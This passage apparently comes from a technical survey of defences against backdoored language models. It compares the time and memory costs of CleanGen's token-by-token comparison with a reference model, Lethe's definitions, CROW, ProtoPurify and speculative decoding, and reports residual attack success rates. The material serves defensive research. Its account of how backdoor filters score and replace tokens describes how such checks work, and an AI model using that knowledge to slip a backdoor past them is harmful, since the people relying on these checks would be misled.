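Under the same assumptions as before, a pool of ten vectors would take 1,200 minutes and break even with heavy fine-tuning after seven models. But a pool this small removes less of the backdoor. In the tests of attack knowledge, ten random vectors left an average ASR of 29%, compared with 8% for the recommended pool.

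### What CleanGen adds to every query

Kim and colleagues object to defences that act while the model is answering, because they add computation and often need a second model. CleanGen does both. It leaves the backdoored weights unchanged and compares the model's output with that of a reference model:

1. The suspect model writes the next k tokens.
2. The reference model calculates, in a single pass, how probable it finds each of them.
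3. CleanGen gives each token the score

   s = probability from the suspect model ÷ probability from the reference model.

4. At the first token with a score of 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.03, the score is 30 and CleanGen replaces the token. If the reference model gives it 0.3, the score is 3 and CleanGen keeps the token.

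*CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the reference model on 2,000 public examples. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model and can even have a backdoor, as long as the same attacker didn't plant the backdoors in both models. Preparing CleanGen took 104 to 109 minutes in *Lethe*'s tests.

When CleanGen checked tokens in blocks of four (k = 4), each token took 1.30 times as long as without the defence. This is an average over five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters, with individual ratios from 1.19 to 1.50. Checking every token separately raised the average to 1.85, because the reference model had to run once per token. Using blocks of 20 tokens raised it to 1.93, because CleanGen often threw away most of a block.

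Li and colleagues derive the best block length from q, the chance that CleanGen replaces any given token. A block takes k passes of the suspect model and one of the reference model, and on average it yields (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) ÷ q tokens. If all passes take equally long, then

time ratio = (k + 1) × q ÷ (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ).

For the measured q of 0.089, the formula gives 2.00 at k = 1, 1.43 at k = 4 and 2.21 at k = 20. It overestimates the delay somewhat, but its minimum is at four tokens, as in the measurements.

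These delays come from tests on harmful prompts. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, so a service with few triggered queries could use longer blocks. If q were 0.02, the formula would give its lowest ratio, 1.20, with blocks of about ten tokens.

CleanGen's 30% delay adds 3 seconds to an answer that normally takes 10. After 4,000 such answers, the added time totals 200 minutes, about as much as a heavy fine-tuning run, and it keeps growing for as long as the model is in use. The reference model also occupies memory throughout, about 14 GB if it has 7 billion parameters. CleanGen therefore suits a model that answers few queries, or one that needs protection while the defender prepares a lasting repair.

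### What Lethe's definitions add

Lethe's permanent overhead is much smaller. *Lethe* reports no testing time for an undefended model, but a fine-tuned model is a reasonable substitute because fine-tuning adds nothing to the prompt or the model. Over the five tests, the fine-tuned models took 158 minutes and the Lethe models took 159. On the three text generation tests, CleanGen took 149 minutes, 15% longer than the 130 minutes the fine-tuned models took.

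Definitions add little computing time because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, while it must write its answer one token at a time. They still take up memory and space in the prompt, and they would cost money on a service that charges by the token.

The fastest defence in *Lethe*'s table was speculative decoding, normally used to speed up models, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. It needed no training and cut testing time to 100 minutes, but the composite attack on Llama-2 still succeeded 100% of the time on both classification datasets.

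### How the cost grows with model size

For methods that train or run the model, computing time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed. CROW's time grew a little more slowly than model size. When the number of parameters rose 86%, from 7 to 13 billion, the time rose from 2.20 to 3.35 minutes for Llama-2 and from 2.24 to 3.78 minutes for CodeLlama. Some of the time probably didn't depend on model size.

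The running time of ProtoPurify's edit could grow faster than the number of parameters, because the edit decomposes weight matrices. A full singular value decomposition of an n × n matrix takes a number of operations proportional to n³. Llama3-70B has matrices about twice as wide as those of Llama3-8B and 80 layers instead of 32, so the decomposition would take about 8 × 2.5 = 20 times as long, for roughly nine times as many parameters. Faster methods exist when the weight change has only a few components, as it does after LoRA. After full fine-tuning, the change can have thousands of components per matrix, so the edit may take longer than the 5 to 10 minutes even at 8 billion parameters.

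Preparation also takes longer, because each pair of models takes longer to train. If all the times grow by the same factor, the break-even number stays the same, but the service has to use much more computing time before the first customer arrives. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB for its weights alone, so each run would need at least two 80 GB GPUs.

Few experiments go beyond 8 billion parameters. CROW, Lethe and BD-VAX have results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and NEEDLE has results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. After purification with Lethe, the composite attack had an ASR of 5.2% on the larger Llama-2 and 3.1% on the smaller one, at about the same clean accuracy. ProtoPurify's experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so its speed and effectiveness on larger models are unknown.
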